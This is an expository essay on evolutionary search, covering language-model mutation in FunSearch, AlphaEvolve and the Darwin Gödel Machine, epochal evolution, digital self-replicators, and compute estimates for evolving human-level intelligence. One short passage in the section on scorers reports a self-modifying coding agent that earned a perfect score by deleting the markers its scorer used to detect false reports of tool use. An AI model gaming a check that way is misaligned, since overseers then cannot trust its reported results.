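Lehman and colleagues compared random mutation with mutation by a language model on a program for four-bit parity, which adds four bits and takes the remainder after dividing by two. They introduced up to five bugs (four misnamed variables and a 3 in place of the 2) and tested whether a single mutation could fix them all. The success rate of random mutation fell exponentially with the number of bugs, and none of 100,000 attempts fixed all five. A language model with 300 million parameters, very small by current standards, was able to fix all five. Its success rate changed little as misnamed variables were added, but the incorrect 3 had a larger effect.

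This is the Jump problem again, with a gap of five. If a random mutation had one chance in a hundred of fixing each bug, it would fix all five about once in ten billion attempts. The five repairs are not independent for a language model, because a model that recognises what the program is for can correct all the names together. Knowing roughly what the solution looks like therefore makes the jump much easier.

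The same knowledge lets a language model write the XOR of 100 inputs directly, as a designer would, without using the scores. That knowledge doesn't help with the XOR of an unknown subset of inputs, because the model has nothing to recognise, so the limits on hidden targets still apply.

On real software the advantage is smaller. *Enhancing Genetic Improvement Mutations Using Large Language Models* (2023) compared a language model's edits to existing Java code with random edits. With the two more detailed prompts, 292 and 230 of the model's patches passed all the tests, against 166 and 91 for two standard kinds of random edit. A patch can pass without improving the program, as long as it breaks nothing the tests cover. The random edits produced over 50 per cent more distinct patches.

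More recent systems keep a much larger share of what they generate. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) records 121 runs of four such systems. One of them, GEPA, accepted 429 of 2,137 programs, or one in five, while only about one in 180 blind circuit mutations was usable. The tasks and acceptance rules differed, so the ratio between these rates doesn't measure the model's advantage.

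### FunSearch

FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets. In eight dimensions there are 6,561 points whose coordinates are all 0, 1 or 2, and the task is to choose as many as possible with no three in a line. There are around 3^1,600 possibilities to search. FunSearch evolved a short function that gives each point a priority, rather than evolving the list of points directly. A fixed program then went through the points in order of priority, adding each one that did not complete a line.

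The first version of the function gave every point the same priority. If the fixed program takes tied points in numerical order, it selects the 256 points with no coordinate equal to 2, because every other point completes a line with two of these 256. The best evolved function produced a set of 512 points, larger than any previously known. The search used on the order of a million samples from the language model, and only four of 140 runs reached 512.

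Part of the success comes from searching for a program that generates the list instead of searching for the list directly. The program is an indirect encoding, which again suits answers with a regular structure. In a related problem, a few lines of code generated a set of more than 200,000 vectors.

People also contributed between runs. On that related problem, FunSearch first raised a lower bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184. Romera-Paredes and colleagues then read the program, noticed that it treated certain coordinates symmetrically, and restricted the search to symmetric solutions. That raised the bound to 2.2202, so most of the gain came after people narrowed the search.

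FunSearch also evolved a rule for packing items into bins as they arrive, starting from the usual "best fit" rule. With 100,000 items, best fit used 3.79 per cent more bins than a theoretical minimum, while the evolved rule used 0.03 per cent more.

The choice of language model made little difference to these results. Romera-Paredes and colleagues regarded the model mainly as a source of varied, syntactically valid programs that occasionally contained an interesting idea.

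### AlphaEvolve

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), the successor to FunSearch, relies much more on the language model. It uses stronger models, puts more information into the prompts, and evolves whole files of up to hundreds of lines, whereas FunSearch evolved a single function of 10 to 20 lines. It needs thousands of samples instead of millions.

One task was to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices with as few multiplications of individual numbers as possible. The school method takes 64, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. AlphaEvolve evolved a program that uses gradients to search for multiplication methods, and this program found one that takes 48 and also works for complex numbers. The starting program was standard, and 15 successive mutations changed its optimiser, how it scored errors and how it used random noise.

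On more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction in about 75 per cent of cases and improved on it in about 20 per cent. Many of the improvements were small. In 11 dimensions, for example, it fitted 593 spheres around a central sphere of the same size, and the previous record was 592.

Google has also used some of the programs. One, a new scheduling rule for its data centres, recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing capacity. Another made one operation in training the Gemini language models 23 per cent faster, which shortened the whole training by 1 per cent. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so it slightly sped up the development of its own successor.

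Novikov and colleagues tested what the evolutionary part contributes by giving the model the same starting program every time instead of programs from the store. Results were worse on both tasks they tried, matrix multiplication and the touching spheres. Using only a small language model also made the matrix results worse. They ran each version three times.

Others have since beaten several of AlphaEvolve's records. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its open-source system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

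### Comparison with plain repeated sampling

A language model can also write many programs independently, with no store of earlier programs and no selection until the end. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested whether evolution beats this by comparing it with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems. They also tried a sequential version that shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran, regardless of score. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem, enough for 500 to 800 generations of ShinkaEvolve. These are six of the nine problems.

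| Problem | Better is | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent samples | Sequential samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing | higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| First autocorrelation inequality | lower | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Uncertainty inequality | lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Sums and differences of sets | higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
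| Heilbronn triangles | higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Touching spheres, 11 dimensions | higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

Of the nine problems, independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four, and sequential sampling on six. AlphaEvolve's column is not a fair comparison, because AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so luck may account for some of the differences.

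This seems to contradict AlphaEvolve's test, in which removing evolution made the results worse. The touching-spheres problem suggests how both findings can be right. AlphaEvolve gave each new program the best arrangement found so far and rewarded it for improving it, so progress could accumulate over a long run. A $20 search falls far short of 593 spheres with any of the three methods. On several other problems, a good language model can write a strong optimiser in one or two attempts, so selection adds little.

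The recorded runs fit this explanation. Pelleriti and colleagues found that in runs of about 100 proposals, the best program was typically only four edits from the starting program on contest problems and six on mathematical ones. By contrast, Thompson's tone discriminator needed thousands of generations. When only a few edits build on one another, the result depends more on what the model can put into a single proposal than on accumulating small improvements.

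Many of the later improvements also only adjusted numbers in the code. Pelleriti and colleagues took 15 programs from partway through the mathematical runs and tuned their numerical settings with a conventional method, using 24 evaluations for each program. Thirteen of the tuned programs equalled or beat the best program that the full run later found.

### Circuits

Novikov and colleagues also gave AlphaEvolve an arithmetic circuit from Google's TPU, a chip for running neural networks. Engineers had already optimised the circuit heavily. AlphaEvolve rewrote the circuit's description in Verilog, the language chip designers use, and removed some unnecessary bits. The designers confirmed that the new version was correct and planned to include it in a coming chip. The software that turns Verilog into gates had independently made the same saving, so the practical gain was small.

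A year later Google DeepMind made a stronger claim. In its web post *AlphaEvolve* (2026), chief scientist Jeff Dean says the system proposed a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went into the silicon of the next TPUs. The post gives no figures for chip area or power, and Dean may mean the same circuit as in 2025. The post also describes AlphaEvolve as a regular tool in TPU design, which suggests that the engineers find it useful.

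Researchers in Brno have tested two kinds of learned mutation on approximate 8-bit multipliers, for which more measurements are available. Galeta and Sekanina trained a small neural network to fill in hidden parts of previously evolved circuits. During the search, the network estimates which gate to change and what to change it to, and the program draws its mutations from those estimates. Galeta and Sekanina compared this method with ordinary random mutation in 576 runs for each error limit. Among the best tenth of the results, the learned mutations gave significantly smaller circuits in the same running time when the permitted error was 3 or 5 per cent, but not when it was 4 per cent.

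The network sometimes led the search into a dead end, so after 50 generations without progress the program went back to random mutation until the score improved. Each error limit also needed its own network, and all the training circuits were 8-bit multipliers, so the method has not yet been shown to help with larger ones.

In *Multi-Objective Coevolution of Prompts and Templates for Circuit Approximation*, Tomasovic and Sekanina (2026) used a general language model with no special training. They wrote each multiplier as a list of logical expressions, often hundreds of lines long, and asked the model for a new multiplier with a given error and area. Because the best wording for the request was unclear, they evolved the prompts too. A prompt scored well if the model's answers to it were valid circuits with errors close to the target.

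The evolutionary search started from working approximate multipliers. For 32 combinations of error and area, it found 24 circuits that no other known 8-bit multiplier, including the 24,912 in an existing library, beat on both measures. With a different measure of error, it found 23. For comparison, a hill climber used one fixed prompt and made the same number of calls to the model. Each method had ten runs, and every evolutionary run beat every hill-climbing run. But the measure used to compare the runs rewarded a wide range of good circuits, which favours a population. The hill climber lacked both the population and the evolving prompts, so the test can't show which of the two mattered more.

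The method needed 10 to 100 times fewer circuit evaluations than Cartesian genetic programming (CGP), but it did not save time. Scoring a circuit took half a second, while each call to the large model took ten seconds. A short run with 450 calls took about three and a half hours, while a CGP run for one error limit takes between 8 minutes and two and a half hours on an ordinary processor. When evaluations are fast, random mutation can make up for much of the lower quality of its variations by testing more of them.

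### Agents that rewrite their own code

A coding agent is a program that lets a language model read files, edit them and run tests. Since the agent is itself code, it can evolve. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) evolved such agents in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. In each round, an agent from an archive reads records of its own failures and modifies its own code to produce a new agent. The new agent then attempts real software problems from the SWE-bench benchmark, and joins the archive if it can still edit code.

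The best agent solved 20 per cent of the problems at the start and 50 per cent after 80 rounds, an average gain of less than 0.4 percentage points per round. The agents gained better editing tools and learned to make several attempts and choose among them. Versions without the archive, or without self-modification, did worse.

The language model inside the agent never changed, so the search could only make better use of abilities the model already had. Newer models soon passed 50 per cent on this benchmark with simple agents that people had written, so replacing the model raised the score more than 80 rounds of rewriting the code around it did.

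### The scorer

A search that needs fewer evaluations can use more computing on each one. FunSearch needed a scorer that took no more than 20 minutes on one processor, and a million evaluations at that limit would take about 330,000 processor-hours. AlphaEvolve can use about 100 hours of computing to evaluate one candidate, so the same total would be enough for about 3,300 candidates. This allows tests that need much more computing, but they still have to be automatic, and Novikov and colleagues exclude anything that needs experiments by hand. FunSearch also works best when the score measures degrees of success, so the difficulty with flat landscapes remains.

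A language model can exploit a weak scorer as readily as blind mutation did in the evolved radio. One experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine was meant to stop agents from falsely reporting that they had used a tool. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers the scorer used to detect such reports.

More often, the search fits the test too closely. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs evolved for programming contests and rescored them on the contests' private tests. Two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30 per cent of their problems. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve's public score rose while its rating on the private tests fell by 1,610 points. Another system gained 1,606 points on the same problem.

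Noisy scores cause similar errors. Gideoni and colleagues had several methods design agents for competition mathematics, and scored each design on three passes through the problems. The designs that scored highest had often just been lucky. Their accuracy dropped on new problems, where all of them did worse than a simple majority vote among several answers from the model.

### Variety and prior knowledge

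Random mutation rarely produces anything good, but it keeps producing new variants. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had language models mutate a small program 300 times in a row and accepted every valid result, with no selection. In 87 per cent of these chains, more than 93 per cent of the mutations returned to a program structure that had already appeared. The chains often alternated between two or three programs. Random mutation showed no comparable convergence.

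The programs were short and the programming language had few instructions, so larger programs may leave more room for variety. The models also had no scores or other programs to react to. But systems without these limits show a milder form of the problem. In Pelleriti's runs, about 30 per cent of the lines of code that the models added were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same lineage, and this share grew during the search in 118 of the 121 runs. Islands and rules that reject near-copies help counteract this, but they can't supply ideas that the model lacks.

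Results therefore depend heavily on the information the model has about a problem, and some of that comes from the user. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing includes expert hints, such as the kinds of arrangement to try and a suitable optimisation package. It reached its best published result in all three runs with these hints, but in only one of three with a plain description of the problem. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems, and Gideoni and colleagues cite its finding that telling the system about a relevant theorem could determine whether it improved a bound or got stuck.

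People also still mostly choose what to search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, reports that experts spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that led it to valid solutions. The uncertainty inequality shows how much this choice can matter. AlphaEvolve and all three methods in the $20 comparison improved the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then reformulated the problem so that the search covered a wider class of functions, and all three methods reached 0.3482 with the same budget. The reformulation improved the bound about twenty times as much as the original search had, and it helped plain sampling as much as it helped evolution.

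## Do evolving systems improve gradually or in jumps?

Knowing how many evaluations a search needs is not enough to predict when it will make progress. On OneMax the score rises by about one point at a time, while on the Needle problem it stays at zero until the search finds the solution. Many evolutionary runs fall between these two cases, with the best score staying flat for hundreds of generations, rising within a few, and going flat again. Palaeontologists see a similar pattern in fossils and call it punctuated equilibrium.

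### Epochs and portals

Erik van Nimwegen and James Crutchfield developed a theory of this pattern, partly with Melanie Mitchell, who had helped design the Royal Road. They call the flat periods epochs and the rises innovations. *Optimizing Epochal Evolutionary Search* (van Nimwegen and Crutchfield, 1998) uses a fitness function called the Royal Staircase. In one version, a string has eight blocks of eight bits, and its score is one plus the number of blocks, starting from the left, that are all ones before the first that isn't. If the first three blocks are all ones and the fourth isn't, the string scores 4, whatever the remaining blocks contain.

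Suppose the best strings in the population all score 4. Nearly all mutations in the last five blocks are then neutral, so they accumulate while the best score stays at 4. The population drifts through the huge set of strings that score 4, which van Nimwegen and Crutchfield call a neutral network. Eventually some string has seven ones in its fourth block, and a single flip completes it. They call such a connection to a higher network a portal. The new string scores 5, so it has about a quarter more offspring than the others. If its descendants survive, they soon take over, and the next epoch begins.

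The first string through a portal often dies out, either because it happens to leave no offspring or because a mutation breaks one of its finished blocks. In the recorded runs, the best score jumped and fell back several times before an innovation lasted.

With a population of 200, reaching the top of this staircase took 500,000 evaluations on average, but some runs took fewer than 100,000 and others well over a million. *Optimizing Epochal Evolutionary Search*, a companion paper with the same main title, reports a standard deviation of 40 to 55 per cent of the average across four versions of the staircase, with 500 runs for each. So even someone who knows the fitness function and every setting of the algorithm can predict only roughly when a particular run will finish.

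### How the wait grows with the number of changes

Sometimes no neutral path leads to a portal, and the population has to pass through strings that score worse. *Metastable Evolutionary Dynamics* (van Nimwegen and Crutchfield, 1999) estimates how long this takes. Suppose an improvement needs *w* particular bits to change, and a string with only some of the changes is less fit than the current best. The population has *M* strings, each bit mutates with probability *μ*, and the best strings have σ times as many offspring as the weaker ones.

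1. In each generation, about *wMμ* offspring of the best strings acquire one of the *w* changes.
2. Such a string is at a disadvantage, so its line of descendants lasts only about 1/ln σ generations. In that time, the chance of acquiring one particular further change is about *μ*/ln σ.
3. The line needs *w* − 1 further changes, which can come in any order, so it succeeds with probability (*w* − 1)! × (*μ*/ln σ)^(*w*−1).

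Multiplying the first and last quantities gives the chance of success per generation, and the expected wait is one over that:

generations ≈ 1/(*w*! *Mμ*) × (ln σ/*μ*)^(*w*−1)

The next table applies the formula to a population of 1,000, a mutation rate of one in a thousand, and a twofold advantage for the best strings. For comparison, the last column gives the wait if a single mutation had to make all the changes, as when the (1+1) EA crosses a gap.

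| Changes needed | Generations, through weaker intermediates | Generations, all in one mutation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 350 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 80,000 | 1 million |
| 4 | 14 million | 1 billion |
| 5 | 1.9 billion | 1 trillion |

Tolerating weaker strings for a few generations shortens a population's wait considerably, but each further change required still multiplies the wait by more than a hundred. The disadvantage of the intermediate strings has much less effect. If the best strings had four times as many offspring instead of twice as many, the wait for three changes would rise fourfold, to 320,000 generations. A population is therefore likely to escape by the route that needs the fewest simultaneous changes, even if the intermediate strings on that route are very poor. The wait in simulations followed nearly the same pattern, though the best fit needed a small correction because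 real lines of descent branch.

Drifting along neutral routes is much faster than crossing gaps. When van Nimwegen and Crutchfield put two-bit gaps into a Royal Staircase with five-bit blocks, the epochs became 50 to 250 times as long. Without the gaps, they had to lengthen the blocks to twelve bits to make the epochs about as long. So in the time it takes to cross one two-bit gap, a drifting population can search seven more bits, or 128 times as many combinations. But the search time grows exponentially with the number of neutral bits, since finding one particular setting of *L* bits takes on the order of 2^*L*/(*MLμ*) generations.

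A larger population also helps less with neutral search than this formula suggests. In simulations, doubling the population shortened the wait by only about 40 per cent, because the members were close relatives and often explored the same strings. Doubling the mutation rate shortened it by about 60 per cent, because the relatives moved faster and also spread out. Adding processors to evaluate a larger population would therefore give diminishing returns during an epoch.

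### Tierra and Avida

The staircase is a made-up problem with steps of equal height, so evolving computer programs give a better idea of what a jump can produce. The ecologist Thomas Ray described an early system, Tierra, in 1991. He wrote one program that copied itself and let its descendants mutate and compete for memory and processor time. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) recounts that the descendants diversified into forms that included parasites and symbiotic programs. Tierra did not reward programs for doing anything besides copying themselves.

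Chris Adami, a physicist at Caltech, wanted a system for controlled experiments. According to O'Neill's *Digital Evolution* (2003), he regarded Tierra as a "proof of concept" and built Avida, in which a program earns extra processor time for useful calculations. The programs still start from a handwritten ancestor that can copy itself.

In 2003 Lenski, Ofria and colleagues ran an experiment in Avida, which they reported in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*. The programs received binary numbers and could earn processor time by computing any of nine logic functions. Their only built-in logic instruction was NAND, which outputs 0 when both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. The hardest function was EQU, which outputs 1 wherever two numbers have the same bit. It takes at least five NAND operations, and the shortest program for it has nearly 20 instructions that must all work together.

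Lenski and colleagues doubled the reward for a function with each NAND operation it needed, from a factor of 2 for the simplest functions to 32 for EQU. Under this scheme, 23 of 50 populations evolved EQU, but none did when the researchers rewarded only EQU.

The populations that evolved EQU had already evolved simpler functions and reused parts of them. Someone watching only for EQU would have seen the ability appear suddenly, because a program either computes EQU or it doesn't. The researchers could trace the complete ancestry of the successful programs, and some mutations that were harmful when they occurred were essential steps. These populations had crossed valleys of the kind described by the formula, though only narrow ones.

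Toffoli's objection to fitness functions that contain the design partly applies here, because people chose the nine functions and set higher rewards for the harder ones. But nobody specified how to build EQU from the others. Lenski told O'Neill that the environment had to favour some of the transitional forms, but not all, and could favour them for doing something quite different from the final function.

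Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014), in *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, ran a later experiment without graded rewards, so programs gained no more from computing hard functions than easy ones. The first programs could compute only NOT, and none of 50 populations evolved EQU. The researchers then added parasites. A parasite could infect a program if the two computed at least one function in common, and it took 80 per cent of the program's processor time. With parasites, 17 of 50 populations evolved EQU.

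The parasites made familiar functions dangerous, so a host gained by switching to a new one. Switching back helped only briefly, because many parasites could compute four or five functions and still infect older kinds of host. When the experimenters removed this variety by repeatedly keeping only one host and one parasite, the hosts became no more complex than hosts without parasites. Parasites that could no longer evolve had a smaller effect than evolving ones. Competition can therefore produce intermediate steps that nobody planned, although people designed the rules of infection and the list of functions.

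### Programs that start to copy themselves

Tierra and Avida begin with a program that already reproduces. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) started without one. Their "primordial soup" held 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. They ran the strings as code in BFF, a language with ten instructions, so most of the 256 possible byte values do nothing. Some of the instructions copy a byte from one place to another.

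In each round, called an epoch, the system pairs programs at random, joins each pair into one string, runs it, and cuts it in two again. A program can overwrite any part of the joined string, so it may change itself or its partner. There is no fitness function, but a program that happens to copy itself over its partner has two copies in the next round.

In 40 per cent of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 rounds, or about a billion pairings. In three of 1,000 runs, they did so within 128 rounds. Takeovers could come at any point in a run. In well-mixed soups, a successful replicator typically filled at least half the soup in a time proportional to the logarithm of the soup's size, as expected from repeated doubling.

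Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arose mainly from programs modifying themselves and one another, not from lucky random strings. Their main evidence was that replicators rarely took over at the start of a run and still took over without mutation. But they could detect a replicator only after it had spread, and most replicators don't get that far. When they put a handwritten one into a random soup, it took over within 128 rounds only 22 per cent of the time.

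Members of the same Google team have since revised this explanation. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, used a test that detects a single replicator by running it repeatedly with random partners. They then compared the soup with drawing programs at random, using a slightly different version of the language.

| Source of programs | Programs tested before the first replicator, on average |
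|---|---|
| Programs interacting in the soup | 5 million |
| Random bytes, all equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes, in the proportions the soup tends to write | 1.7 million |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the useful number 64 made more common | 94,000 |

Interaction is about six times faster than uniform guessing, but guessing with a sensible mix of bytes is much faster than either. The number 64 helps because it is the distance between the starts of adjacent programs. As in the searches with language models, a little knowledge about what solutions look like helped more than the evolutionary process did.

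The comparison is less one-sided when the random process can change only a few bytes at a time, as the soup does. When it changed one byte in 200 per step and all values were equally likely, the random process needed 950 million programs, far more than the soup. With the best mix of bytes, it needed 1.9 million and was again faster than the soup.

Knierim and colleagues also tested whether replicators form by combining pieces that earlier copying had assembled. They cancelled any interaction that joined pieces beyond a set level of complexity. Replicators still appeared, delayed only moderately by the strictest limits that allowed copying at all, but they no longer took over. Interaction between programs is therefore necessary for replicators to spread, but not for them to first appear.

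### How large were these jumps?

One in 29 million random strings is a replicator, which is roughly the chance of getting 25 heads in a row. Most of the 512 bits in a BFF program can therefore vary without preventing it from copying itself. A computer that runs millions of programs can easily find a replicator by chance.

The same team's failures show how quickly this changes with the replicator's length. In SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, the shortest replicator they could write was 60 bytes long, and in a variant it was 25. A replicator placed in either soup often took over, but none arose from random programs in billions of executions. If all 25 bytes had to be exactly right, a random string would succeed about once in 10^60 tries. Some bytes are probably flexible, so the real odds are better, but they are still far worse than in BFF. A version of the language Forth has a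 replicator only one byte long, and replicators took over nearly all its soups within 1,000 rounds.

The replicators in BFF could arise without earlier steps because the jump was short. EQU required too long a jump, so it needed intermediate rewards or parasites to evolve. None of these experiments produced a large, complicated ability from random code in one jump.

### Could an observer have seen them coming?

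Elapsed time probably doesn't help predict when a BFF replicator will take over. If every new random program has the same small chance of being a replicator, a soup that has run for a million rounds is no closer to producing one than a soup that has just started. An observer using Knierim's test would notice the first copy before the takeover, but might have only a few dozen rounds to act, and would also see many replicators that never took over.

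A longer sequence of steps has more visible intermediate progress. Inspecting the genotypes on the Royal Staircase could reveal a nearly complete block while the score was still flat. In Avida, the simpler functions were visible long before EQU, but they were not a reliable sign that it would evolve. Of the 50 populations with rewards for every function, 27 never evolved EQU.

Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) studied a more complicated case in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*. They started with 524,288 random 32-byte programs in machine code for the Z80, a real processor. They divided the programs among 32 separate areas, each with its own polynomial to evaluate. A program that evaluated its area's polynomial correctly was more likely to interact with others, but it still had to evolve its own way of copying itself.

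The first successful replicators were long chains of instructions that copied two bytes at a time. They filled the whole program and left no room for arithmetic, so the number of polynomials solved fell as they spread. Later, replicators that used a single block-copy instruction took over. These needed only a few bytes, and the number of solved polynomials then grew. The compact replicators always appeared before this growth, so they were a useful warning of it, but an observer who watched only the number of solved polynomials would first have seen a decline.

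The useful intermediate steps were also hard to guess. When Cicala and colleagues gave the whole population one task at a time, from easy to hard, it did poorly on the harder polynomials. It did markedly better when the tasks followed an order reconstructed from the ancestry of earlier successful programs. In their system, the best evidence about which steps led to a difficult ability came from runs that had already evolved it.

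### Where the growth stopped

These systems kept changing after self-replicators appeared, which is when people sometimes expect evolution to continue by itself towards ever greater complexity. In the Z80 soups of 2024, several generations of replicators displaced one another, and some formed groups that coexisted. But in a Forth experiment, later replicators stayed broadly similar to the first, and very short ones hardly changed.

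Cicala and colleagues found that progress depended on how they arranged the population. When all 524,288 programs worked on the same polynomial, they could solve at most 15 of the 32 polynomials, all among the simplest, even with partial credit for nearly correct answers. The divided population did much better when 5 per cent of interactions were with a program drawn from the whole population, because solutions to easy tasks could then become starting points for harder ones. With no exchange between areas, it solved nothing beyond straight-line formulas, and with 50 per cent it did worse on the hard tasks than with 5 per cent.

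Even in the better arrangement, the programs eventually stopped improving, which the researchers attribute to the 32-byte limit and to the programs having no way to cooperate. In a larger version with 64 areas, some programs evaluated sixth-degree polynomials. Programs also solved more of the harder tasks when the researchers built copying into the system instead of having it evolve, since the programs could then use all their bytes for arithmetic.

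The Avida experiments stopped at EQU because it was the hardest function on the list. Evolution might have gone further with a longer list, but someone would have had to write it or find a source of new challenges that doesn't run out. Zaman's populations without parasites became slightly more complex than their ancestor, but Zaman and colleagues explain this as drift away from a minimum, because nothing simpler than the ancestor could survive.

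Agüera y Arcas and colleagues suggested in 2024 that the first replicators might be only the beginning, and asked how much complexity could arise in such systems. The complexity reached so far is modest, amounting to arithmetic in 32-byte programs on tasks that people chose. Knierim and colleagues still expect recombination to be powerful, as it is in biology, but no longer think the interactions in BFF model it well. They write that finding a good computational version remains an open problem.

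## How much computation would it take to evolve human-level intelligence?

Natural selection went much further than any of these artificial systems. It produced the human brain without a designer, so perhaps a fast enough computer could do the same. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers both cite human evolution as a reason to expect human-level artificial intelligence (AI) this century. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, turned one version of this reasoning into an explicit argument:

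1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human intelligence, then doing so is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes.
3. Before long, computers will be fast enough for genetic algorithms to match, on a human timescale, all the relevant optimisation that natural selection carried out in our past.
4. Therefore, before long, genetic algorithms will be able to produce systems with human-level intelligence.

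Nobody in this debate disputes the first premise. "Non-hard" here means that a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, and that intelligence evolves on most planets with life. The alternative is that workable designs are rare, no smooth path leads to them, and intelligence evolved on Earth through extraordinary luck.

They also describe a looser argument, in which evolution's success shows only that the problem can't be extremely difficult, so engineers will probably solve it by some method. That argument requires no estimate of computing power, but it requires separate grounds for optimism about engineers. Both arguments depend on the second premise.

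### Counting neurons

The third premise is partly a matter of arithmetic. Scoring the candidates usually takes most of the computing in an evolutionary algorithm. To score an artificial brain, the computer would presumably have to simulate it developing, learning and thinking, so Shulman and Bostrom count neurons instead of animals.

1. About 10^19 insects are alive at any time. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, 10^5, there would be 10^24 insect neurons. This is generous, because most small insects may have only a few thousand.
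2. Another factor of ten covers all other animals, which gives 10^25. Humans hardly matter here. Before farming there were fewer than 10 million people, with fewer than 10^18 neurons between them.
3. Nervous systems are less than a billion years old. Running a billion years in one year means simulating 10^25 neurons a billion times faster than life, which is as much work as simulating 10^34 neurons at normal speed.
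4. The last step is to multiply by the cost of simulating one neuron for one second, in floating-point operations (additions or multiplications of ordinary decimal numbers).

That cost depends on how much detail the simulation needs.

| Model | Operations per neuron per second | Computer speed needed, operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons, treated abstractly | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 |
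| Very simple neuron | 1,000 | 10^37 |
| Electrically realistic neuron | 1.2 million | 10^40 |
| Realistic neuron divided into many compartments | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 |

Shulman and Bostrom report a range of 10^31 to 10^44 operations per second. The upper end follows from their inputs, but the lower end is a thousand times lower than those inputs imply. At 10^31, each neuron would get only one operation every 17 minutes. They may have removed the last three factors of ten twice.

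The correction strengthens their conclusion. The fastest supercomputer at the time, Japan's K computer, performed 10^16 operations per second, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years. A century at that rate would make a machine like the K computer 10^15 times as fast, bringing it to 10^31 operations per second. That is just enough for the low end they reported, although they wrote that even a century of such progress would not close the gap. Reaching 10^34 would take about 120 years.

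### What an engineer could leave out

This estimate includes the activity of every nervous system, much of which an engineer could probably avoid simulating. Natural selection favours intelligence only when it helps animals survive and reproduce. Bigger brains use more energy and may take longer to mature, and where most animals die young, learning has little time to be useful. Much of the selection on Earth was also driven by contests unrelated to intelligence, such as the one between parasites and immune systems. Mutations that had always been lethal kept recurring, and evolution had no way to use the similarities between mutations' effects. An engineer could select for intelligence directly, order the tests by difficulty, and score a brain with a short test instead of simulating its whole life.

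Shulman and Bostrom thought these savings could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and found no good basis for choosing between them. The next table shows the corrected range after each saving.

| Saving, orders of magnitude | Speed needed, simplest neurons | Speed needed, most detailed neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^34 | 10^44 |
| 5 | 10^29 | 10^39 |
| 10 | 10^24 | 10^34 |
| 25 | 10^9 | 10^19 |

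Estimates range from less computing power than an ordinary laptop has to 10^23 times that of the K computer, and the higher figure already assumes a reduction of five orders of magnitude.

The results on simpler problems help explain why nobody can narrow this estimate down. How much work a better search method saves depends on the problem. Swapping whole blocks lowers the bound for twenty deceptive traps by about five orders of magnitude, and by more for longer strings, but no method saves a meaningful amount of work on a hidden target. Estimating the saving for intelligence would require knowing the shape of its fitness landscape.

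Even the obvious improvements may be hard to carry out. In the Z80 experiments of Cicala and colleagues, putting tests in order of difficulty worked less well than using an order taken from the ancestry of successful programs. Nobody has a record of ancestry for artificial minds, and the partial one biologists have for animals doesn't list which abilities a simulation should reward.

### The evolution anchor

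In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra published a forecast of when AI would have an effect at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. Cotra estimated the computation needed to train such a system in six ways, each based on a biological comparison, or "anchor". The evolution anchor was the total computation in all animal brains since neurons first appeared. Cotra reasoned that human designs and training methods should be at least as efficient as natural selection, so this total gives a rough upper limit. This anchor had 10 per cent of the weight in the forecast.

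Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes the calculation. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor was about as simple as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs perhaps 10^4 operations per second. About 10^21 such animals were alive at any time, over roughly 10^16 seconds:

10^21 animals × 10^4 operations per second × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 operations

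Cotra's figure is a total number of operations, while Shulman and Bostrom give operations per second. Running their computer for the full year, about 3 × 10^7 seconds, would take 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^51 operations. The bottom of that range almost equals Cotra's figure, because both amount to 10^25 operations per second for all living brains together. One estimate starts from worms and the other from insects, so their agreement is mild evidence that the number of animals is about right. It is little evidence about how much computation a neuron requires, since both figures assume very little. With the electrically realistic neuron, the total would be about 4 × 10^47.

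Sempere objects that a rerun of evolution would have to simulate the world the animals live in as well as their brains, just as a program that learns to play Go has to keep track of the board as well as run its neural network. The amount of extra computation depends on how detailed the world must be. Sempere's examples range from the computer game Minecraft, which needs hardware capable of about 5 × 10^11 operations per second, to a planet with a full atmosphere.

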